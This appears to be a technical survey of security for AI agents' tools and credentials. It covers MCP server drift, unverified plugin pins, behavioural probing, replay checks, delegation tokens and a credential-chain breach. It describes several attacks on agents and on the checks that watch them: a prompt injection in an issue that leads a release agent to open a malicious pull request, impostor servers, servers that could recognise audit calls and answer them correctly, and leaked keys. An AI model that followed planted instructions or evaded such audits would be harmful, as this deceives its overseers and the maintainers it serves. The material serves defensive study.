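| Request that leads to the fake credential | Off | The response contains the credential |
| Ordinary request | On | The tool works normally |
| Request that leads to the fake credential | On | The response doesn't contain the credential |

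The tests include the ordinary request because a sandbox that blocked everything would also keep the credential out of the response. The tests confirmed 150 cases. In 136 of them, the exact text of the credential appeared in the response. Other evidence, such as a changed file, confirmed the remaining 14.

The study's abstract also highlights that 787 of the 4,806 servers (16.4 percent) can use files although their category doesn't suggest it. This is a much weaker result, since a server may need files for an ordinary reason, such as storing an agent's memory. Huang and colleagues use the figure only to decide where to look.

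The researchers disclosed 13 findings to the software's maintainers, including two in Anthropic's Git server, which lets an agent work with a repository. One tool could create a repository outside the intended workspace. Another could add files from outside the repository, and a later call could display their contents. The maintainers have fixed both flaws. The researchers confirmed the second by making all three calls, but identified the first by reading the code, because the first exposes files only through later calls to other tools.

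The main uncertainty is how often Huang and colleagues inferred the right boundary, which they did not measure. A boundary that is too narrow would make legitimate access look like a flaw. The 13 disclosed findings have better support, because for 11 of them the source code or configuration contained evidence of the intended limit, such as a check that didn't work or a fixed storage folder. The other two rely on what the tool's description implies.

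### When an undeclared effect is part of the job

The description of `release-notes` says that it updates the changelog, which requires writing a file. The comparison correctly shows that the author didn't declare the write, but no user would be surprised by it.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less innocent example. A tool that offers weather forecasts also saves each city the user asks about, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may want this data for later recommendations, but the tool could return a forecast without it. The paper counts a tool as inconsistent if it has any undisclosed effect or if its main function differs from its description. It found inconsistencies in 9.93 percent of 19,200 tools, most commonly descriptions that claimed more than the tool did.

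A reviewer can ask whether the tool could do what it promises without the effect. By this test, updating the changelog is necessary, but the weather tool's analytics are not. The web page cache falls in between, since the skill could work without it but would have to fetch pages again. Even a necessary effect justifies only the access it needs, and updating the changelog doesn't require write access to the rest of the repository.

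Most undeclared effects are probably innocent. Wu and colleagues attributed 81.1 percent of the mismatches they classified to developers' oversight. Among undeclared sequences that read one file and write another, only 8 percent appeared malicious. Both figures rely on rules and a language model to infer intent from the skill, which is difficult even for a person. The remaining 18.9 percent is still about 31,000 mismatches, too many for a reviewer to assume good faith.

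It is less clear who should decide. The author knows the purpose best but has an interest in the answer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that users who install a skill consent to its description and, if they read them, its instructions. They can't have agreed to an effect that neither mentions. Leaving the decision to the agent is risky. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't need.

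Marketplace operators can report a mismatch between a skill's declared access and what its code can do, but they don't know what each user will ask for. *SkillScope* (2026) judges a skill's actions against the user's task, because an action that one task requires may be excessive for another. The same skill could therefore be acceptable to one team and not to another. *SkillScope* confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, and 7,033 of the 16,743 tasks it tested triggered them.

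That leaves the choice to the team that deploys the skill, which knows the task and bears the consequences. Metere also gives the choice to the operator. In the companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the operator or someone acting for them sets a skill's verification level before the agent starts, and the system rejects a manifest that claims a higher level than its signer may approve.

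For `release-notes`, the team should ask the author to declare the write and limit it to `CHANGELOG.md`. If the team instead set the scanner to ignore the mismatch, the scanner would also ignore a later version that wrote to the build script, because the warning would be the same.

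## Checking that a tool is still the one that was reviewed

When an auditor finds that a skill's declaration matches its code, the result holds only for the version the auditor compared. Drift is any change in a tool, its description or its behaviour after review. Some drift is malicious. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, uses the common name "rug pull" for a server that changes its behaviour after an initial audit. It also points out that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity or the integrity of their content, so a client trusts a server because of its address or its location on the machine. Most drift is probably ordinary maintenance, but it can still invalidate a review.

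### Four things that can change separately

A tool has a name, a description that the model reads, code that runs when the model calls it, and often a service behind that code. For the release agent's `create_pull_request` tool, the description is the text that the server returns in response to `tools/list`, the code is the server's program, and the service is the code host. The server's operator can rewrite the description without changing the code. The code host can change how it handles new pull requests while the server's program stays the same.

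The table shows which checks would reveal each kind of change.

| Change | Version number | Digest of the description | Digest of the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another server takes over the name | Not if it copies the number | Not if it copies the text | Yes, if its code differs |
| The publisher rewrites the description | Only if the publisher also changes the number | Yes | Only if the hashed files contain the text |
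| The publisher changes the code | Only if the publisher also changes the number | No | Yes |
| The service behind the code behaves differently | No | No | No |

A digest of the description should also cover the argument schema, because the model reads both. A digest of the code covers only the files that were hashed, which may not include libraries the tool downloads at installation.

The last column doesn't apply to the remote pull-request server because the team can't hash its program. Red Hat (2026) warns that the operator of such a server can change what it returns without any commit, review or automated test in the project that uses it.

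### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

A digest of the code gives the strongest protection in the table, but only if a program checks the files it loads against that digest. Four popular coding agents did not do this for their plugins.

Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which can pin each plugin to an exact Git commit. The commit's identifier is a 40-character digest, so the pin should fix the plugin's contents. On 17 September 2026, AIR Security published *Plugin4Shell*, a report on a flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that the files they received matched it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. According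 to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the user didn't need to click anything.

The missing check is a simple comparison between the identifier of the plugin commit the agent received and the full identifier in the pin. If they differ, the agent should refuse to load the plugin. The check has to run on the user's machine, where the files arrive. AIR Security therefore said that no marketplace could fix the flaw and told users to update their agents.

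Two of the four vendors had released fixes by 21 September. Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists Claude Code as safe from version 2.1.179 and Codex from version 0.146.0. GitHub had no fix for Copilot at that point, and Gemini CLI will not get one because Google has discontinued it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), dated 6 October, lists the same two versions.

An auditor who finds a pinned plugin in an older release record should therefore also check the agent's version. If the agent ran Claude Code 2.1.170, for example, the pin shows which commit the team intended to load, and the auditor needs other evidence of what the agent loaded. A digest of the installed files from the day of the release would be sufficient. The files on the machine today are weaker evidence, since an update may have replaced them.

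### What the MCP registry records

The official MCP registry, where publishers list their servers, keeps a record of each version. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. The registry held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one version. For those 8,900, Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next, across 37,160 transitions.

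| Type of change | What happened | Servers with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent | The identifiers stayed the same, but the description or destination changed | 40.58% |
| Additive | The publisher offered a new package or address alongside the old ones | 20.96% |
| Breaking | The publisher withdrew a package or address | 15.67% |

Some servers had more than one type of change, and 51.1 percent had at least one.

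Most of these "silent" changes are less alarming than they sound. Every rewritten server description counts as silent, and 36.4 percent of the servers had one. This description is a summary of the server, which the registry limits to 100 characters. It is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads.

The 370 servers (4.2 percent) that moved a remote address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a migration from a takeover. The change mainly affects clients that look up the server's name again, because a client with the old address saved in its configuration would still contact the old host.

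None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the format has no place for one. The publisher of the release agent's pull-request server could add a tool, or rewrite the instructions in a tool's description, without changing the registry entry. The census therefore can't measure the changes that matter most for an agent's access. Kraishan recommends that the registry version tool definitions and that a change of host require the user's consent again. Until the registry does so, a team that wants to detect changes to tool definitions has to store its own digest of what `tools/list` returns.

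### Why re-auditing the most changeable servers misses most changes

If a few servers account for most of the changes, a registry auditor might save effort by re-examining only those. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this on 120 snapshots of the same registry, taken from 30 April to 28 July 2026.

The registry entries of three quarters of the servers never changed during the study, and the most active 5 percent of servers accounted for 61 percent of all changes. This conflicts less with the census than it seems to, because the census's 51.1 percent covers only the 4,547 servers with several versions, which are 21 percent of the whole registry.

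Bharti ranked the servers by how often they had changed in the first 44 or 60 days, then checked which ones changed afterwards. Re-auditing the top 5 percent would have caught about 20 percent of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed, and about 10 percent of all servers whose descriptions changed.

The ranking failed even though past changes predict later ones. Among servers present from the start, 13.8 percent of those that changed their description in the first half of the study also changed it in the second half, compared with 2.8 percent of the others. But only 613 of the 12,193 servers in the 44-day window had such a history, about as many as the 609 audits that a 5 percent budget allows. Once the auditor has re-examined those servers, the ranking provides no basis for choosing among the rest. In addition, about half of the later changes were on servers that joined the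 registry after Bharti made the ranking, and new servers change their descriptions more often than old ones.

Bharti recommends storing a digest of the description with each audit result and repeating the audit whenever the digest changes. Across the whole registry, this would mean about 39 repeat audits a day. Auditing every server weekly would also cover new servers, but would require about 2,700 audits a day. A team with only a few servers does not need a ranking, because it can compare every digest each time the agent starts.

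Results from Bharti's own scanner show why the digest is more useful than the audit date. Of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to a description that the publisher had replaced, and only 13 of those 747 had passed their expiry date. For 379 of the 747, the description was already out of date when the scanner checked it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

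The study covers only the text in the registry, so the three quarters of servers that "never changed" could include some whose tools began to behave differently while their entries stayed the same.

### Testing behaviour with ProbeID

To find out whether a tool still behaves as it did, someone has to call it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a program that does this with recorded test calls:

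1. When a team approves a tool, ProbeID generates test calls that fit the tool's argument schema, including boundary values and optional arguments.
2. It sends them to the trusted tool and stores the responses as a reference. It first removes details that always vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the fields in a standard order.
3. Before the agent uses the tool later, ProbeID secretly picks some of the stored calls at random and sends them to the tool now on offer.
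4. It scores the difference between each new response and the stored one from 0 (identical) to 1, then averages the scores.
5. If there is only one candidate, ProbeID accepts it when the average is at or below a threshold and otherwise abstains. If several tools claim to be the approved one, it picks the closest, but only if that tool is within the threshold and clearly closer than the next.

In the experiments, the threshold for a single candidate was

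$$s + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

In the threshold formula, s is how much the trusted tool's responses vary when ProbeID repeats the same calls, m is the number of test calls, and δ is the accepted probability of error, which the researchers set at 5 percent. If a tool always gives the same answer to the same call, s is zero, so the threshold is 0.24 with 32 calls and 0.06 with 512.

The number of calls matters because an altered tool's responses can be mostly right. In one test, an altered copy of a medical calculator changed one field among several, so the average difference was only 0.093. ProbeID accepted the copy with 32 calls and rejected it with 512. A stricter comparison that scores any difference as 1 gave an average of 0.37, so 32 calls were usually enough to reject the copy, but it works badly for tools whose answers naturally vary.

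Both comparisons can miss rare changes. If a tool gives wrong answers to 15 percent of inputs, eight random calls have a 73 percent chance of including at least one wrong answer, but the tool may still pass. In another test, Chen and colleagues altered tools to answer wrongly on one input in twenty, and 14 of 22 local tools still passed even when every stored call was used. Errors at that rate produce an average difference of 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.06.

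ProbeID also has to run the tool, so the tool must be read-only or have a test environment that the team can reset. This requirement makes ProbeID awkward to use for the release agent. Testing `create_pull_request` would require a spare repository to avoid opening several hundred pull requests in the real one. The issue tracker would need a test project with fixed issues, and the search server's results change as the web changes. A server that returned correct answers while secretly copying the data elsewhere would pass every test.

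### Seven tools that changed at fixed versions

Chen and colleagues also recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers, all pinned to exact versions, and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, excluding three other cases that the test setup had caused.

Three of the seven tools report the weather, so users want new answers from them. The fourth recommends pages from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service. Its average difference from the reference rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days, while two other tools on the same server didn't change. The researchers attribute the change to the online service the tool queries, but they did not identify the cause.

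The last three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers' development kit accepts a range of versions of the library that checks arguments, and the reinstallation brought in one with differently worded error messages. A digest of the server's own package would not have detected this, but a digest of the complete installation, including libraries, should have. No digest on the user's machine would have detected the documentation tool's change.

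None of the seven changes appears malicious. They show that behaviour can change while the version number stays the same, but not how often servers become malicious. With a limit of 32 calls per tool and the stricter comparison, ProbeID rejected three of the seven. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded call, which makes the threshold higher than the largest possible difference, so ProbeID could not have rejected them.

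### The effect on an agent's work

In another experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a set of tests for agents that use MCP servers. The researchers replaced four servers, including a unit converter and the medical calculator, with altered copies with the same names and descriptions. They ran the tasks with and without ProbeID controlling access to the tools.

Afterwards they repeated the agent's calls on the genuine servers. A call was "corrupted" if the agent had received a value the genuine server would not have returned, and a task was "tainted" if it included at least one corrupted call. "Calls checked" leaves out calls they could not compare this way, such as those that returned images.

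| Servers | Gate | Calls checked | Corrupted calls | Tainted tasks | Calls refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | Off | 1,388 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Genuine | On | 1,347 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | Off | 1,476 | 93 (6.3%) | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | On | 1,159 | 20 (1.7%) | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The gate prevented most of the corrupted calls and raised no false alarms, but more than half of the tasks still contained a wrong value. All 20 remaining corrupted calls went to two tools whose changes the test calls never triggered. One of these tools computes the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier under a name. The test calls used invented names, so the genuine and altered versions both returned a message that no such matrix existed, and more calls with invented names would not have exposed the change.

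The benchmark's measure of success stayed at 100 percent in all four conditions. A language model also rated how completely the agent had done each task. Its average scores were between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10, and were no lower with the altered servers. These scores are less reliable because the rater was the same model as the agent. Still, a team that monitored only whether its agent finished tasks would not have noticed that the servers had been altered.

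The gate also needed around 500 test calls per check. The stricter comparison with 32 calls used about a fifteenth as many test calls and left 22 corrupted calls and 8 tainted tasks. The researchers chose that setting after seeing earlier results on the same tasks, so it may do less well on others.

### Binding an agent to its set of tools

The checks so far cover one tool at a time, but an agent's access can also change when somebody adds a tool. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a signed certificate that covers the agent's model and all its tools. A program lists each tool's identifier, version, digest and permissions, then puts the list into a standard form and computes a single SHA-256 digest from it, which goes into the certificate.

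When the agent requests access to a credential, a verifier recomputes the digest from the agent's current tools. If it differs from the certified digest, the verifier denies access until a person or organization authorizes the new set of tools. For example, an agent certified for writing code and running tests would lose its access if it gained a web browser. New conversations don't change the digest, so ordinary use doesn't require new approval.

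Under this scheme, the release agent on the laptop would fail the check because of the search server, but only if the verifier receives a complete list of tools. If the agent's harness left the search server off the list, the digests would match. The scheme is also weaker for remote tools. The digest covers the source code of open-source tools but only the public name, version and interface of closed ones, so a change to the program behind the pull-request server's address would go unnoticed.

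### Verification by replay

A valid certificate doesn't prove that the agent ran the declared model. Zhou proposes to check this by replay. The verifier gives the declared model the recorded input from an earlier run, using the same settings, and compares the new output with the recorded one. The sender must have signed the input, because otherwise a compromised agent could invent an input that fits its output.

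Suppose the verifier replays n runs and finds no discrepancy. Let p be the share of all requests on which the agent's real model would fail the comparison. If the runs are independent, all n pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, as with the random sample of workflow files that contained no agents. Setting this probability to 0.01 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 99 percent confidence:

$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

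With 50 clean replays the bound is about 9 percent, and with 200 it is 2.3 percent.

The bound limits how often a substitute model would fail the comparison, so its value depends on how well the comparison detects substitutes. Zhou's basic measure is the share of matching characters. The threshold is 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose, because a model may phrase the same answer differently each time. Outputs from different providers' models match at 0.114 on average, which is slightly above the prose threshold, although Zhou describes it as well below. A typical substitute would therefore pass the test for prose. Zhou also describes a stricter test that combines four measures of similarity and flags an output if any of them is too low.

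Some models also reproduce their own output poorly. In Zhou's measurements, the match between repeated runs ranged from 0.987 for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. With a model like Kimi K2.5, a mismatch is weak evidence that anyone substituted the model.

Replay tests the agent's model, not the services behind its tools. If the pull-request server had returned a false result during the original run, the recorded input would contain that result, and the declared model would still reproduce the same output.

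The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same under audit as in use, and that the replayed requests are a random sample of the ones it normally handles. ProbeID also relies on the first assumption, so it keeps its choice of test calls secret. A server that recognized them could answer those correctly and change everything else. If the release team replayed only runs where its agent drafted changelog entries, 200 clean results would put no bound on how often the agent's output differs when it publishes a package. Even with a random sample, a bound of 2.3 percent allows a different output on about one request in 44, and publishing requests may well be rarer than that.

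## Whose authority a credential carries

Replaying the release agent's runs might confirm that the declared model prepared version 2.4 of the library, but the package registry has no record of an agent. The registry's log shows the maintainer who created the publishing token. An auditor needs other sources to find out what used the token and who requested the release.

Authentication establishes who is calling a service, and authorization determines what the caller may do. Most services never check delegation, the relationship in which one party acts on behalf of another. Suppose an outsider writes an issue telling the release agent to open a pull request that removes a security check, and the agent does so through the pull-request server. The code host recognises the server's credential, which allows pull requests, so authentication and authorization both succeed. No maintainer wanted the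 change, but nothing in the request shows on whose behalf the server sent it.

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. Security guidance from Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that attackers can turn MCP servers that act as intermediaries into confused deputies.

The NIST design principle Azarang quotes, on tracing actions to the entity behind them, is control SA-8(22) in the agency's catalogue of security controls. According to the accompanying discussion, the system must identify that entity uniquely, record the sequence of actions and protect the record from tampering. Authenticating every caller correctly is therefore not enough to meet the control.

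### Four ways to let the release agent publish

A maintainer starts the release workflow by hand, and the team could give its publishing job a registry credential in four ways.

| Credential | What the registry can record | What a thief could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A maintainer's own token | The maintainer who created it | Publish every package in that account |
| Token of a shared service account | The account | Whatever the most demanding script needs |
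| Token of an account for this agent only | The agent | Publish this library until someone revokes the token |
| Short-lived token for one run | The run and, through it, who started it | Publish this library for a few minutes |

The team currently uses a maintainer's own token. If a different maintainer starts the run, the registry's log names the wrong person. Even when it names the right one, an auditor can't tell the agent's uploads from those the maintainer made at the command line. Uploads by someone who stole the token would look the same. Revoking the token would also break anything else the maintainer uses it for, so people have a reason to delay revoking it.

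With a shared service account, the auditor at least knows that nobody published from a personal account. But if the team's nightly test script and its website job use the same token, the log doesn't show which one acted or who started it. If the token leaks, the team has to find every copy before replacing it safely.

An account that only the release agent uses solves most of these problems. The team can limit it to one package and disable it without affecting anything else, and an upload that matches no workflow run is suspicious. The registry still doesn't record which maintainer started the run, so the auditor has to look that up in the workflow's history, matching the upload to a run by time.

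A short-lived token can be linked to the job that requested it. GitHub Actions can give a running job a signed statement of its repository, workflow, commit and run, and of the account that triggered it. Some package registries, including PyPI and npm, accept this statement in exchange for a temporary publishing token, so the team doesn't have to store a registry secret. On PyPI the token lasts 15 minutes. If someone steals a token at a random point in its lifetime and nobody notices, it stays usable for half that lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and seven and a half minutes for a PyPI token.

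An attacker who can edit the workflow file doesn't need to steal anything, because the altered job can request a valid token of its own. The trail is also limited by what its first entry records. If a schedule or another bot triggered the run, the statement doesn't include the name of a person who asked for the release.

Judged by SA-8(22) alone, the maintainer's own token can do better than the agent's dedicated account. When that maintainer starts the run, the log records the person on whose behalf the agent acted, whereas with the dedicated account it records only the agent. The auditor needs a record of both the person and the agent. Two arrangements could provide this, but only the short-lived token does so without matching logs by hand.

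### How an MCP client gets its token

Besides the registry, the agent uses remote servers, such as the one that opens pull requests. For these, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification bases authorization on OAuth. The MCP server is the protected resource, and a third party, the authorization server, signs in the user and issues the tokens. The two servers may belong to different organizations, and Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that such deployments rarely involve just a user and one application.

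The release agent's client would get its token as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with a 401 error, which normally includes the address of a metadata document and may include the scopes needed, such as `scope="files:read"`.
2. The client reads the metadata document to find out which authorization server to use. If the error had no address, it tries standard locations on the MCP server, as the Model Context Protocol specification already required in November 2025.
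3. The client reads the authorization server's own metadata, records its identifier (the issuer) and obtains or supplies a client ID.
4. It generates a one-time secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains a value derived from the secret, the scopes and a `resource` parameter with the address of the MCP server.
5. The user signs in and approves. The browser returns a temporary code to the client, usually with the issuer's identifier, which the client compares with the one it recorded.
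6. The client exchanges the code and the one-time secret for an access token, naming the resource again. The secret shows that whoever redeems the code also started the request.
7. The client attaches the token to each request, and the server checks that the authorization server issued it for this server.

The `resource` parameter protects against a dishonest server operator. Suppose the operator of a remote search server configures it to name the same authorization server that the pull-request server uses. The developer signs in as usual, and the client sends the resulting token to the search server. If the token were good for any server that trusts this authorization server, the operator could use it to open pull requests. But the client gave the search server's address in the `resource` parameter when it requested the token, so the pull-request server must reject it.

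Clients have to send the parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it. In that case the MCP server's final check matters most. An auditor can test this check by presenting a token issued for one server to another, which should return a 401 error. The restriction doesn't stop someone from stealing a token and using it at the server it was issued for, because MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

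The rules on scopes can leave an agent with more access than a reviewer would expect. If the first error lists no scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` field. In the specification, that field is meant to hold the minimum for basic use, but a server's developer could list everything there. Later, if the agent attempts an operation that its token doesn't cover, the server returns a 403 error that lists the missing scopes. The client then requests those plus all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any.

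An agent that begins the day reading issues and later opens a pull request may therefore end the day with one token that allows both. The procedure has no step that removes a scope the agent no longer needs. To know what the agent could do at a given time, an auditor needs the scopes of the token it held then, which may be broader than those in the first request. A client setting that fixes the requested scopes, such as the one in Claude Code, should limit this accumulation of scopes.

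### What the three latest revisions changed

These rules arrived in stages, so which of them apply depends on the revisions that the client and server support.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
| --- | --- |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers must publish where their authorization server is; clients must name the intended resource |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients can request scopes step by step; they can find authorization servers through OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard; they can identify themselves with a metadata document |
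| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when it is present; they must keep credentials from different authorization servers apart; the older way of registering clients is deprecated |

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made the largest difference to token reuse. According to its change list, the resource parameter is meant to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A client from before that revision may request a token without specifying where the token will be used.

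The recommended way for clients to register has also changed. In June 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) still recommended dynamic registration, in which a client registers itself with an authorization server and receives a new ID. In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended metadata documents instead. The client's developer publishes a description of the client at a web address, which serves as the client's ID. Every installation can then use the same ID, and only someone who controls the website can change the description. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists dynamic registration as deprecated, but deprecated features remain for at least twelve months, so an auditor will keep finding clients that use it.

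The July 2026 issuer check guards against mix-ups between authorization servers. An agent connected to several MCP servers may use several authorization servers, and the operator of a dishonest one could trick the client into sending it a code that an honest one had issued. The client must now stop if the issuer in the response differs from the one it recorded. The protection is still incomplete because authorization servers *should* include the issuer but don't have to, and the client accepts a response without an issuer if the server has never advertised that it includes one. The maintainers expect to make the issuer compulsory in a later revision.

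The same revision ties a client's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so the client can't offer them to another one. These changes apply between the client, the MCP server and the authorization server. If the pull-request server uses one powerful credential to access the code host for all its users, that credential remains just as powerful after July 2026.

### Is the client who it says it is?

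The July revision also removed the opening handshake in which the client and server exchanged identifying information. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, each request now carries the client's identity. An auditor might hope to use this to distinguish the release agent's calls from other calls.

Clients identify themselves in a field called `clientInfo`, which holds a name and version such as `my-app` and `1.0`. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) marks it as optional, although clients should normally send it. The sender fills it in and the protocol doesn't verify it, so any program can present itself as `claude-code`. Under the specification, the field is for display, logging and debugging, and implementers should not base security decisions on it. Even an accurate value identifies only the harness, not the model, the instructions or the person who started the run.

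For agents on a developer's machine, the client ID from the OAuth procedure often proves little more, even though an authorization server has handled it. An example metadata document from Model Context Protocol (2026) sets the client's authentication method to `none` and has the browser return the authorization code to an address on the user's machine. A program installed on a laptop can't keep a secret from the laptop's owner, so a password shared by every copy wouldn't prove anything.

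Another program on the same laptop could therefore use the published client ID, wait at the same local address and ask the developer to approve the request, which would show the familiar name. The Model Context Protocol guidance says that metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. It tells authorization servers to show the address that will receive the code, and recommends an extra warning when all the addresses are local. However, the developer would see the same address for both the genuine program and the impostor.

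A valid token shows that someone signed in and approved a client, and that the current caller has the token. The client supplies its own name, so the name `release-agent` in the server's log is an unverified claim, like the author's name on an unsigned package.

### Why local servers keep secrets in files and variables

The search server on the developer's laptop takes its key from the environment and uses none of this. The Model Context Protocol specification advises developers of such local servers not to follow the OAuth procedure.

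There are practical reasons for that. The harness starts the server and exchanges messages with it directly, so there is no web request for the server to refuse with a 401 error. Both programs already run under the developer's account. A token between them would add little protection, since most programs it might block could read it. The search company may offer only API keys. In an automated job, nobody is at a browser to approve a sign-in.

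The resulting secret usually has fewer restrictions than an MCP access token. An API key may work from any machine and never expire, and its entry in the agent's configuration doesn't show either of these things. Which programs can read the key depends on where the developer keeps it.

| Place | Who can normally read the secret |
| --- | --- |
| File in the home directory | Every program that the developer runs |
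| Environment variable | The program that receives it and the programs it starts |
| The operating system's password store | On some systems only approved programs, on others any program that the user runs |
| Secret store of the automation service | Jobs whose workflow requests it |

In the laptop example, the harness downloads the newest search package at each start and passes it the key, so every future publisher of that package will receive the key too. If the developer set the variable for the whole session, the agent's shell also has it. The agent could then print the key by running `env` while investigating a failed build, which would put the key in the run's transcript, wherever the harness or its vendor stores transcripts.

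A flaw in the editor can have the same result. According to *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, several flaws in the Cursor code editor let attackers run programs on developers' machines and reach API keys and session tokens. Some were still open in April.

Moving the key from a file to a password store protects it from some of these programs, but it doesn't help an auditor find out who used the key. The search company sees the same key whether the developer, the agent or a thief sends the request.

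### Tokens that name the person and the agent

An OAuth standard from 2020 for exchanging one token for another already has a way to record both parties. The `sub` field names the person on whose behalf the call happens, and the `act` field names the party that makes it. For the registry, a token in this style might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.org",
  "sub": "maintainer-2",
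  "act": { "sub": "release-agent" },
  "aud": "https://registry.example.org",
  "scope": "publish:library",
  "exp": 1796429400
}
```

The login service named in `iss` issued the token, only the registry named in `aud` should accept it, and it expires at 00:10 UTC on 5 December 2026. If the agent handed the job to a second agent, a new token could name the second agent and record the first as an earlier actor. The registry would have everything SA-8(22) requires it to identify, provided the login service had authenticated both the agent and the maintainer.

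*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a description of the agent. The design has three tokens. The first identifies the user and is the kind that sign-in services already issue. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits. The third is the delegation, which the user signs; it refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and for how long. A service that receives the delegation can check, without trusting the agent's own account, that this user authorized this agent.

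The objection is that the user approves a scope, not each action. In the example of the malicious issue, the maintainer had authorized the release agent to open pull requests, so the delegation token would be genuine, current and broad enough. The record would show that the agent acted for the maintainer when it was following an outsider's instructions. Narrower tokens reduce the problem, but somebody has to turn "prepare the next release" into a list of permissions before the agent has read the issues.

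In *Agentic JWT*, Goswami (2025) tries to tie the token to the task. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens. The version for agents carries the user's intent and, optionally, the workflow step the agent is carrying out. It identifies the agent by a checksum of its prompt, tools and configuration, so an agent with an edited prompt no longer matches. It also contains a chain of delegations when a task passes between agents. Each agent must prove that it holds its own key, so a stolen token is useless without that key.

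The checksum is the weak point because a client-side library computes it on the same machine as the agent. An attacker who controls that machine could run a different agent and alter the library to report the approved agent's checksum. Zhou's certificate has a similar weakness, because it depends on the harness to supply a complete list of tools. Goswami built a working prototype that blocked out-of-scope requests and replayed tokens, but left the full evaluation to a later paper.

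In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on the same problem, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center proposes a demonstration project built on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, and asks for advice on how organizations should identify agents, delegate access to them and trace what they did. The paper sets no requirements, so SA-8(22) is still the better basis for an audit.

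### The stolen key at Cursor

In October 2026, an attacker used a chain of credentials, starting with a read-only one, to give users of the Cursor code editor a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November, describes how each credential led to the next.

Cursor had issued Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, an access key to read data in a storage bucket. The bucket held records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was permitted to use for training models. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker used it to copy the records. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks had two breaches that month. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, the attackers reached its development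 machines through a cloud provider. Cursor does not say which breach exposed the key.

A small number of the session records contained credentials that nobody had removed. These led the attacker to more data and more credentials.

| Credential | Where the attacker got it | What it opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Exposed by Fireworks | Records of agent sessions, read-only |
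| Credentials in those records | Text of the sessions | Business tools with archived source code, customer support data and credentials that users had sent to support |
| A further credential | Exposed data from an internal system | The cache that serves extensions to Cursor users |

On 29 October, the attacker used the last credential to place the altered extension in the cache. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The copies never passed through Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions. The registry's operator had introduced scans of new extensions for malicious code and embedded secrets after an incident of its own a year earlier, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). Those scans could not have caught files that the attacker placed in the cache.

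Cursor deactivated the vendor's key and replaced every exposed credential it found, starting with the riskiest. It then replaced all other credentials in use on its internal systems, even those with no sign of exposure. It asked outside services to revoke the customer credentials that had been in the data. It also tightened network restrictions so that, where possible, a stolen credential no longer works from an unexpected location.

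An inventory of credentials in the style of the earlier sections would have accurately listed Fireworks as the first credential's holder, one bucket as the resource and reading as the scope. Cursor could have used it to see at once which key to switch off. The entry would have looked reassuring, but a credential's real reach includes whatever it opens, whatever the credentials stored there open, and so on until no new ones turn up. For example, if a member of the release team pasted the registry token into an issue, the agent could use its read-only token for the issue tracker to get the registry token and publish packages.

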